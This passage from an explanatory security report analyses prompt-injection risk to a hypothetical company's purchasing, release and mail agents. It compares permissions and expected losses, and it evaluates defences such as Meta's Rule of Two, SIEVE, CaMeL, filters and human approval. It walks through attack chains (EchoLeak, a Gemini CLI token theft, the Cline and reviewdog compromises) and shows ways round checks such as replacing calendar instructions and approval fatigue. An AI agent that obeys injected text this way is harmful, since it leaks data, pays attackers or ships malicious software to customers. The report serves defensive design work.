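### Ten permissions compared

The table lists permissions roughly in order of how much an attack using them would cost a company like Tolland, from least to most. A dagger marks an answer based on reasoning alone, and "reasoning" in the last column means that every answer in the row is.

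| Permission | Largest single loss | Can it be undone? | When does someone notice? | Outsiders reached | Further credentials | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies without sending | A misleading draft | Yes | On reading it | None | None | Reasoning |
| Spend up to 500 dollars on a card | 500 dollars | Often, by chargeback | On the next statement | None | None | Reasoning |
| Edit public bug reports | A spoiled report† | Yes† | Within hours† | Readers of the report† | A token that can change the code | RyotaK's token trade |
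| Read private code and answer the public | Any private code it can read | No† | When someone reads the answer† | Customers, if the code has flaws† | Passwords left in the code† | GitLost |
| Read an executive's mail | A secret, such as a takeover price† | No† | Perhaps never† | People the mail discusses† | Sign-in codes | EchoLeak, SearchLeak |
| Send mail as an executive | 247,500 dollars in one test | Rarely† | Weeks later† | Anyone in the address book† | The recipient's account | Barracuda's test |
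| Add or change a bank payee | The account's transfer limit | Rarely | When the real supplier complains | The unpaid supplier | None | Reasoning |
| Change live systems | The customer database | Only from a separate backup | Within minutes | Everyone who uses the system | Often | Reasoning |
| Run commands beside secrets | Whatever the secrets open | Keys yes, copied data no† | Probably weeks | Customers, through a release | Yes | Cline's bug-sorting agent |
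| Publish software | No fixed limit† | No, once customers have run it† | About eight hours | About 4,000 downloads | Customers' secrets | Cline's version 2.3.0, reviewdog |

The order is a judgement and would differ at other companies. A law firm that publishes no software would probably put its partners' email last, as the most damaging. Most of the cases are demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do with a permission but are little evidence of how often anyone does it.

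A card with a 500-dollar cap is a much smaller risk than a mailbox, even though only the card can spend money. The card's maximum loss is known in advance and often reversible, whereas a single email about the seal company could add a million dollars to the purchase price. When the Atlas browser came out, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, ranked attackers' goals in much the same way, from biased shopping advice at the mild end to the theft of private email or credentials at the serious end. The weblog that published *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) also reproduces Stuckey's post.

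Permission to read email also carries more risk than it seems to, since the EchoLeak attack did not need permission to send email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that researchers had already found attacks of this kind in a dozen other products.

Changing a supplier's bank details is worse than making a single bad payment because every later payment to that supplier may go to the new account. No company has reported losing money because a prompt injection made an agent change a payee. The nearest evidence is Mellafe Zuvic's test with a mock merchant.

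For commands beside secrets, there is a second case that resembles Cline's. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on automated accounts, summarised an attack that Pillar Security found on the bug-sorting workflow for Google's Gemini CLI:

1. An outsider opens a public bug report with a hidden instruction.
2. The agent reads files on the machine where it runs. Google had removed the repository token from the agent's environment, but an earlier step in the workflow had also saved a copy on disk.
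3. The attacker uses the stolen token to start a second workflow, which has more privileges.
4. That workflow exposes a stronger token, which can change the project's code.

The attacker could then have altered the software that Gemini CLI's users install. Pillar found the same weakness in at least eight other Google repositories. The agent's own token could not write code, so a table based only on direct permissions would have placed the agent several rows too high.

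An attacker with publishing rights can also obtain other people's credentials. In 2025, someone used a maintainer's stolen token to alter a setup component for reviewdog, a code-review tool that many projects load into their pipelines. The altered component leaked those projects' secrets, according to NHI Mgmt Group, and one of the leaked tokens enabled the next attack, on a set of components called tj-actions.

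Permissions in different rows can also combine to cause harm. Chu's survey makes the general point that harm to an agent's owner may come from a series of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone. For example, a mail assistant may be authorised to read board papers and answer customers, but it leaks the papers' contents if it quotes them in an answer to a customer.

### The lethal trifecta

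Few companies will fill in a table like this for every agent, so security writers have proposed shorter tests. The best known is from Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the text that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker.

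The test closely fits the known data leaks. Willison's post lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. One involved a GitHub tool that had all three parts by itself, since it could read public bug reports, open private repositories and propose code changes in public. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. EchoLeak and GitLost have the same structure.

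Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If Tolland connects a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another, the assistant can read private data and emails from strangers, and it can also send data out. Neither vendor has made a mistake, and only Tolland can see the combination.

The trifecta is a poor guide to fraud, however. Suppose the purchasing agent can't access mail or customer records and can't see the card number, which the host program adds when the agent pays. The agent passes the test because it has no private data, but a planted instruction on a catalogue page can still lead it to pay an attacker 4,000 dollars. An agent can also obey an instruction to delete a backup without having any way to send data out. Willison acknowledges the gap, writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and that some of the other risks are "even nastier".

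### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommends for pipelines, tries to fill this gap. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Changing *state* means altering what a system stores, such as an order, a file or a payee's account number. A session is one run of the agent that starts with a fresh input. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs some other reliable check.

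Meta's main example is an assistant much like the one Tolland's chief executive uses. A spam email contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could run in a test environment with no real mail. It could also keep full access but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

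The order in which an agent gains access can also matter. Meta allows an agent to start with the open web and no private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with outside communication turned off. Tolland's mail assistant could look up the guests for tomorrow's meeting online, lose its web access, and then open the mailbox. An instruction on a guest's website might still distort the assistant's briefing, but the assistant could not send the mailbox's contents to anyone outside.

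Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change state as "safe" as long as the agent had no sensitive access. He argued that this combination can do harm without any private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-access property covers every system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sandbox cut off from the company's live systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

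The reply answers the objection, but it makes one of the three properties redundant for fraud and sabotage. Under Ayzenberg's definition, an agent that can change anything important already has access to a sensitive system. The two remaining conditions are that the agent reads outsiders' text and that it can change something that matters. Tolland's purchasing agent meets both because the payment account counts as a sensitive system, so the rule covers the fraudulent purchase and requires supervision. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, a person likewise confirms every reservation and deposit.

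The rule works only if people recognise which systems are sensitive, and failing to do so was the mistake at Cline. A maintainer applying the rule could have concluded that the bug-sorting job had no sensitive access and let it run commands unsupervised, because few people would have listed a shared cache as a sensitive system.

Human approval is also a less reliable fallback than it appears. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, reported by Willison, human review scored 13.6 percent and an automatic check scored 89 percent. The developers did not know which behaviour the researchers were testing. They were supervising an agent's work on code, and a manager who approves two payments a day may well do better. Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

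Neither test ranks the agents that fail it. Under the Rule of Two, a card with a 500-dollar limit and the right to publish software both count as the power to change state. The rule is a good way to find the agents that need attention, and Willison considers it the best practical advice available. To decide which agents to fix first, Tolland needs to estimate the losses each could cause.

### An expected-loss example

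An *expected loss* is the average loss over many repetitions of the same situation. For one permission, a simple version is:

expected loss = hostile attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on an agent running Gemini 4 Carbon, which obeyed the attacker in 2.4 percent of PromptArmor's test runs. At that rate, 2.4 attempts succeed on average. If each success uses up a card with a 500-dollar cap, the expected loss is 1,200 dollars. If the card has a 20,000-dollar limit, as Tolland's present card does, the expected loss is 48,000 dollars. If each success instead gets an 88,000-dollar invoice paid, about the amount in the campaign that Sublime Security reported in October 2026, the expected loss is 211,200 dollars.

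The next table repeats the calculation for three other models from PromptArmor's test.

| Model | Success rate | 500-dollar cap | 20,000-dollar limit | 88,000-dollar invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 1,200 | 48,000 | 211,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3,800 | 152,000 | 668,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5,000 | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 45,700 | 1,828,000 | 8,043,200 |

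The worst model in PromptArmor's table with a 500-dollar cap has a slightly lower expected loss than the best model with a 20,000-dollar cap, because lowering the cap divides the loss by 40, while switching from the worst model to the best divides it by 38. Most companies would gain much less from switching, because they already use a model somewhere in between. The benefit of the cap also does not depend on a measured rate that may be out of date by the next release.

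All these figures leave out detection and recovery, which would lower them by different amounts. Suppose Tolland got back three quarters of its bad card payments but only a tenth of the money it sent by bank transfer. Gemini 4 Carbon's 48,000 dollars in card payments would fall to 12,000, while the 211,200 in bank transfers would fall only to about 190,000. Those recovery rates are invented, but card payments are probably easier to recover than bank transfers.

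The formula also leaves out the monthly limit on Tolland's card. If all 100 attempts came in the same month, the first success would use up the limit. The most Tolland could lose that month is 20,000 dollars, and the expected loss is that amount times the 91 percent chance of at least one success, or about 18,200 dollars. The 48,000 dollar figure applies only if the successes fall in different months. Unlike a limit on each payment, a limit on the total therefore protects Tolland better as the number of attacks grows.

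The expected invoice loss of 211,200 dollars is calculated as if someone pays every invoice the agent forwards. If the accounts staff paid only one in ten, the loss would drop to about 21,100 dollars. The fraction paid is unlikely to stay fixed, since the attacker can improve the story as well as the injection. Trent notes that the October emails included invented earlier replies, which made the bill seem part of an ongoing conversation.

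The success rate is the least certain number. Given the margin of error on Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, the 48,000-dollar figure could be anywhere from 4,000 to 92,000 dollars. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker works, and Dziemian reports that more effort kept producing more successes in Gray Swan's contest. But these uncertainties affect a whole row of the table equally, so they don't change how a 500-dollar cap compares with a 20,000-dollar limit.

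### When the model matters more

Suppose Tolland uses Claude Fable 5.2 for both purchasing and mail, and each agent faces 100 injection attempts. The expected losses are 200,000 dollars through the card and 880,000 through forwarded invoices, or 1,080,000 in total. Tolland should address the larger loss first. Taking away the mail assistant's power to forward invoices would save up to 880,000 dollars. Switching both agents to Gemini 4 Carbon and keeping the card's current cap would save about 821,000, or 76 percent, because a better model reduces losses through every permission. Lowering the card's cap to 500 dollars would save 195,000, about 18 percent, because it reduces only card losses.

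Sometimes a company cannot remove a permission without giving up the agent. An assistant that briefs the chief executive on the seal company has to read the mail about it, and Tolland cannot cap how much that mail is worth to an attacker. Once Tolland has blocked the routes it can find for sending the information out, much of the remaining protection depends on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

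A spending cap also limits very little if the purchasing agent can issue itself new cards. The expected loss is then about the same as it was without the cap, and buying a better model would have been more useful.

A model may also resist some types of harmful action better than others, which a single success rate hides. Intelligibberish's *Your 'Safe' AI Model Isn't Safe When It Has Agency* (2026) summarises a test of agents in five kinds of professional work, including finance and software operations, with conversations of 64 turns. Attempts to steal data succeeded between 65 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, never forwarded a credential or carried out a destructive action. For an agent that can delete a database but sees nothing confidential, such a model could be a better choice than its overall score indicates. A persistent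 attacker might still succeed, so the result supports choosing the model but is only a weak reason to let the agent keep the permission to delete.

### Why averages mislead for publishing

Suppose 2,000 laboratories run Tolland's pump-control software, and cleaning up after a malicious release would cost Tolland 1,500 dollars per laboratory. A malicious release that reached them all would cost 3 million dollars. If the chance of such a release is 1 percent each year, the expected loss is 30,000 dollars a year. That is less than the 48,000 dollars in the card example, which might suggest that Tolland should worry about the card first.

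But 30,000 dollars is an average, and no single year would cost that amount. In 99 years out of 100, no laboratory would need help because of a bad release, and in the other year all 2,000 would, because they all install the same version. Tolland would have to save 30,000 dollars a year for a century to cover that bill, and a company of its size might not survive it. If each laboratory instead had a separate 1 percent chance of trouble every year, the average cost would be the same, but Tolland could budget for it. About 20 laboratories would call for help in a typical year, and in most years the number would be between 11 and 29.

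The average also leaves out most of the people who would be hurt, because the 1,500 dollars is only Tolland's own cost per laboratory. A pump that delivers the wrong dose could ruin months of a customer's experiment, and a script that steals passwords could expose each laboratory's other systems, as the reviewdog attack did for projects that used reviewdog. Tolland might have to pay for some of these losses through lawsuits, but customers would bear much of the rest.

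Past incidents don't help much in estimating how large a loss could be. Cline's unauthorised release did almost no damage, but only because the attacker chose to install a legitimate program. An average of the losses from known cases would mostly reflect the choices of a few attackers.

For publishing rights, two other numbers are more useful to Tolland: the cost of the worst possible release, and the chance of at least one bad release over the years it expects to use the agent. At 1 percent a year, that chance is nearly 10 percent over ten years, which is high for an event that could close the company. The cost of the worst case is often easier to reduce than the probability. If each version went to 20 laboratories a week before the rest, a bad one discovered that week would cost Tolland 30,000 dollars instead of 3 million. An attacker who expected the delay could get around it by writing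 code that stayed inactive for eight days.

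## Limits that hold after the agent has been deceived

Sending each new version to 20 laboratories first would limit the damage from a bad release, whether or not anyone had deceived Tolland's release agent. A model that attackers could hardly ever deceive would make such precautions less important. AI companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much to count on such a model.

### The case for better training and detection

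Attack success rates on some tests have fallen quickly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

The improvement may not depend on making models more capable in general. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly worse on the Gray Swan test, at 2.8 percent.

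In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI also predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist manipulation better than a person, but concedes that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. The Decoder reports that the company is "optimistic" that finding attacks early and responding fast can greatly reduce the real risk.

Companies already accept that their accountants sometimes pay fake invoices. If an agent paid fewer of them, replacing a person with the agent could make the company safer. However, an attacker can rent a copy of the agent's model and practise on it in private, which weakens the comparison with a person.

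### The case for assuming that some attacks will succeed

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but probably never remove it. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the job may not suit a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection. Developers built databases into many websites without protecting them, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

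The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In August, the Directorate was still advising people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026).

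The best evidence for limits that hold after an agent has been deceived comes from tests of repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Newer models probably do better, but a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. PromptArmor, which models its attacks on real ones, describes its test as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

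The two sides are closer than they sound. OpenAI calls prompt injection "an open challenge" and recommends designing agents so that a successful attack can do only limited harm. They differ mainly over how much useful work to give up for safety. Taken literally, the Australian advice would rule out all three of Tolland's agents, because access to a company card, publishing rights or a chief executive's mail is not low-risk. A 2 percent attack success rate seems acceptable to me for a card with a 500-dollar cap, but not for the right to publish software to 2,000 laboratories.

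### Filters that read incoming text

The simplest defence to add to an existing agent is a filter that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads. Many filters flag anything that resembles an instruction, which makes them nearly useless for bug reports. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, built one that tries to tell harmful instructions from helpful ones:

1. The agent's model reads the user's request and the outside text. In doing so it computes *attention*, a set of numbers for how strongly each token draws on the others.
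2. The filter collects the numbers that connect the outside text to the user's request. Instructions that conflict with the request tend to draw on it less.
3. A small classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the text contains conflicting instructions, supporting instructions or none.

With three small open models, the better version of the filter missed 2 to 3 percent of planted instructions on average and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless texts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter missed at least 70 percent of planted instructions in every subject area of the same benchmark. But the researchers created the benchmark themselves, and they measured classification errors rather than completed tasks. The filter also needs access to the model's internals, so Tolland could not add it to a closed model it rents.

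Even a 1 percent false alarm rate can be high. Suppose the chief executive gets 200 outside emails a day, and one in 10,000 contains an injection. In 50 days, one real injection would arrive and the filter would raise about 100 false alarms. If the filter deleted every email it flagged, Tolland would lose two genuine messages a day. If the chief executive had to review each flagged email instead, almost all of them would be fine.

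OpenAI doubts that filters can catch well-made attacks. It describes an email that looked like ordinary office business and told an assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. To catch such an email, a filter has to recognize the deception, often without the context that would expose it.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* also points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that a small filter model can't solve but the agent's larger model can. A filter as capable as the agent would avoid this, but it would slow down every request and cost more to run.

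### Checks on the proposed action

A defence can also ignore how the text looks and examine what the agent is about to do. SIEVE, the defence by Liang and colleagues that scored so differently on two benchmarks, works like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into a map of the expected tool calls. The map also records where each value should come from, such as the request itself or a particular field in an earlier result.
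2. Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the map. If the call and all its values match, it runs.
3. If something doesn't match, or the code can't tell, SIEVE gives the call a score between 0 and 1. It approves calls that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest.

The score is a weighted sum:

0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

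A language model judges how necessary the tool call is for the user's task. The other terms measure how closely the agent's stated reason matches the request, how reliable the source is, and how much harm the tool could do. A money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, so the last term adds nothing to its total. If the model gives a transfer the maximum score for necessity, with 0.8 for relevance and 0.5 for source, the total is 0.83 and the agent sends the money without asking anyone. The protection therefore still depends heavily on one model's judgement.

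Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with three other defences on AgentLure, the harder benchmark. IPIGuard restricts the agent to a plan made in advance, DRIFT adjusts its rules as the task proceeds, and ARGUS checks for evidence that supports each action.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% |
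| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% |

IPIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked more than half of the legitimate tasks. SIEVE reduced task completion by only 2.5 percentage points. When another model that knew SIEVE's scoring rules rewrote each attack once, the attack success rate rose to 7.5 percent, and a real attacker could keep rewriting.

All 19 attacks that beat SIEVE in the main test succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, email or calendar event, and the attacker had replaced those instructions completely. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item from an introductory meeting. The attacker had altered the calendar entry so that the action item was to share a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE had no genuine version to compare it with.

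### One purchase under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, which goes instead to a reading model that has no tools. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and records where every value came from.

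Suppose Tolland's office manager asks for 40 boxes of filter cartridges, for at most $1,300, from the cheapest of three approved suppliers that can deliver by Friday.

1. The planning model writes a short program from her request alone. The program opens the three catalogues, gets each price and delivery date, drops any supplier that would be late, and pays the cheapest one left.
2. The interpreter opens the catalogues. The planning model never sees them.
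3. The reading model takes one page at a time and returns only a price and a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The number of boxes and the spending limit come from the manager, the suppliers' account numbers come from Tolland's own records, and the lowest price, 30 dollars, comes from a supplier's page. The total of 1,200 dollars gets the same label as the price, because the interpreter calculated it from the price.
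5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the payment against a rule that Tolland has written.

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids a payment if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. That rule would block this legitimate purchase, since the supplier wrote the price. Tolland could instead require that the account number come from its own records and that the total not exceed the manager's limit. This looser rule would allow the payment of 1,200 dollars.

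Suppose one catalogue page contains a hidden instruction to pay 4,000 dollars to a stranger. The reading model may be fully deceived, but it can't pay anyone. The program has no step for a second payment, and the stranger's account is not in Tolland's records. The hidden text can at most change the price or date that the reading model returns for that page. Because the model reads each page separately, a seller can't change a rival's price.

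CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. Tolland could require that a person approve any payment above $1,300. The checker follows every path through the plan's code, and if it finds one that reaches such a payment without approval, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries to fix the plan. This saves the time and money of running a plan that would fail at the last step. However, the checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

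### What newer versions of CaMeL protect and cost

CaMeL was first tested with models that are now several generations old. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with newer ones and found a weakness when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly handled it as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which trusted the whole request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

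The same thing could happen at Tolland if the purchasing agent asked the mail assistant to announce an order and pasted in the supplier's delivery note. In multi-CaMeL, the improved version, agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool.

The table shows attack success rates in 949 attacked runs for each model and setup.

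| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two old models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. The attacks came from AgentDojo, where a good score is weak evidence of safety, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because the planning model can't follow instructions in text it never receives.

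On a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. CaMeL ran without rules like Tolland's payment rule, which could block more tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

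Tasks fail partly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it has any results. If a catalogue page lists a replacement for the old cartridge under a new part number, an ordinary agent can look up the replacement. CaMeL's program can do so only if the planning model included that step in advance.

### Limits outside the agent

A company can also set limits in systems the agent cannot change, such as its bank, its mail server or the npm registry. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where staff can give refunds but software caps the amount because the company expects some customers to lie.

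David C relays a simple rule for choosing such limits: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails Tolland's chief executive has no right to forward the executive's mail, so the assistant would lose that right after reading the stranger's email. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Tolland's assistant, for example, would lose most of its powers when it opened the first outside email of the day.

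Limits on particular actions, such as a single-use card, a list of permitted recipients or a short-lived publishing credential, leave most of an agent's work unaffected. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges.

Without testing a model, Tolland can calculate how much protection comes from some of these limits, such as a $1,300 cap on a single-use card. The effect of pipeline limits is harder to calculate, but sandboxes and network rules stopped many of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried on real GitHub workflows.

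The number of tasks the agent could no longer complete alone depends on the company, and Tolland can estimate it from its own records. Suppose it placed 250 orders last year, and 215 went to approved suppliers for 1,300 dollars or less. The proposed limits would have sent the other 35, or 14 percent, to a person. If 20 of those were routine orders from one expensive supplier, Tolland could raise the limit for that supplier, leaving only 15 for a person to handle.

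### When to ask a person

An approval step makes sense for actions that could cause serious harm or be hard to undo, as long as the approver can recognise a bad request. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples are deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network. The Directorate also says the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into skipping approval.

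At Tolland, a person should approve any payment to a new supplier, software release, change to a live system, or message from the chief executive's account to the finance team. A 1,200-dollar order from an approved supplier doesn't need approval, because the card already limits the loss.

A deceived agent may also misdescribe the action it submits for approval, so the approval screen should take details such as the payee and amount from the action itself, as with outgoing mail. Similarly, OpenAI says that when ChatGPT detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

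The approver also needs something to compare these details with. For the cartridges, the screen could show that Tolland paid 30 dollars a box last time. CaMeL's labels would also help, because a manager is more likely to question an account number if the screen shows that it came from an email that arrived this morning.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. If the mail assistant asks the chief executive for approval 40 times a day, that makes 10,000 requests over 250 working days. If one of them is an attack, an executive who always says yes is right 99.99 percent of the time, and careful reading would seem pointless almost every day.

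Evidence about approval fatigue with AI agents is thin. The study of 1,053 developers, in which human review scored far below an automatic check, suggests that people supervise coding agents poorly, but it doesn't show that their supervision got worse with repetition. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) mentions research linking approval prompts to fatigue and contrasts these prompts with the automatic monitors in Claude Code's auto mode. In replays of recorded cases, the monitors blocked 96 to 100 percent of misaligned uses.

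The monitors did well, but an attacker can't adapt to a monitor during a replay, and misaligned uses may not resemble prompt injections. A monitor that is a language model can also be deceived. It probably makes sense to use monitors for small, frequent actions and have people review rare, large ones.

Tolland could measure how carefully its staff read approval requests. Once or twice a month, it could send the office manager a harmless fake request with, say, the wrong account number. If she approved three out of ten, the approval step would stop about 70 percent of such attacks. With a model that obeys 2.4 percent of attacks, about 0.7 percent would get past both the model and the manager. The true figure could be higher, because a story good enough to fool the model may also be more likely to fool her.

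### Tolland's agents after the redesign

The table shows one way to apply these designs.

| Agent | What it does unattended | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Reorders known goods from approved suppliers, up to 1,300 dollars an order | New suppliers, larger orders, subscriptions and new delivery addresses |
| Release agent | Labels bug reports and reproduces bugs on a disposable machine | Replies in its own words, code changes, releases and changes to live systems |
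| Mail assistant | Sorts, summarises and drafts, and arranges meetings with people on a short list | All other sending and all forwarding |

CaMeL suits the purchasing agent well because the manager usually knows what she wants before the agent reads anything. The agent can no longer search the open web for a bargain and buy it. If a new seller offers cartridges at 25 dollars a box, the agent can report the offer, but the 200-dollar saving has to wait until someone checks the seller. Tolland should also lower the card's monthly limit. At 20,000 dollars, it would still allow 15 bad orders of 1,300 dollars each.

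The release agent becomes two agents, neither of which holds any secrets. Tolland can no longer fix a bug overnight with nobody awake, because an engineer has to review the fix in the morning and approve the release.

The mail assistant is the hardest to redesign. If the chief executive says "deal with this morning's mail", a planning model can't write a useful program without seeing the mail, and once it has, the senders can influence the plan. Tolland could treat such open-ended requests differently from specific ones. If asked to tell Friday's guests that the meeting has moved to another room, the assistant can plan the messages in advance and send them if the guests are on the list. For an open-ended request, it would only sort, summarise and draft. Replies would then wait for the chief executive, so if the chief executive spent the day on a plane, a customer who needed an answer by noon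 wouldn't get one in time.

### What still gets through

None of these designs prevents a biased choice among permitted sellers. If the manager asks for the cheapest cartridges, the program compares numbers, and a seller's description has little effect. If she asks for the best ones, the reading model has to judge the sellers' own descriptions, and planted text can decide the result. Every step of the plan still runs correctly, and the money goes to an approved account. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the underlying weakness *branch steering*, in which outside text determines which of the plan's existing paths the program takes, though it can't add a new one.

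The spending limit at least keeps the overcharge small. With 1,300 dollars for 40 boxes of cartridges, a favoured seller can charge at most 32.50 dollars a box, which makes the whole order 100 dollars more expensive than the honest offer. The limit can't ensure that the cartridges are any good.

An attacker can also mislead a person through an agent that has no power to act. Suppose an email leads the mail assistant to report falsely that another company is bidding for the seal maker. The chief executive might then raise Tolland's offer by half a million dollars, even though the assistant only wrote a summary. Before making a decision of that size, the chief executive should read the original email and call someone who would know about a rival bid.

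Attacks can stop work even when they fail to steal anything. On AgentLure, the undefended agent completed every task without an attack but only 47.5 percent under attack. With SIEVE it completed 43.8 percent under attack, even though SIEVE blocked most of what the attackers wanted. Someone who sent Tolland 300 hostile bug reports in an afternoon might gain no access, but an engineer could spend the next day sorting the real reports by hand.
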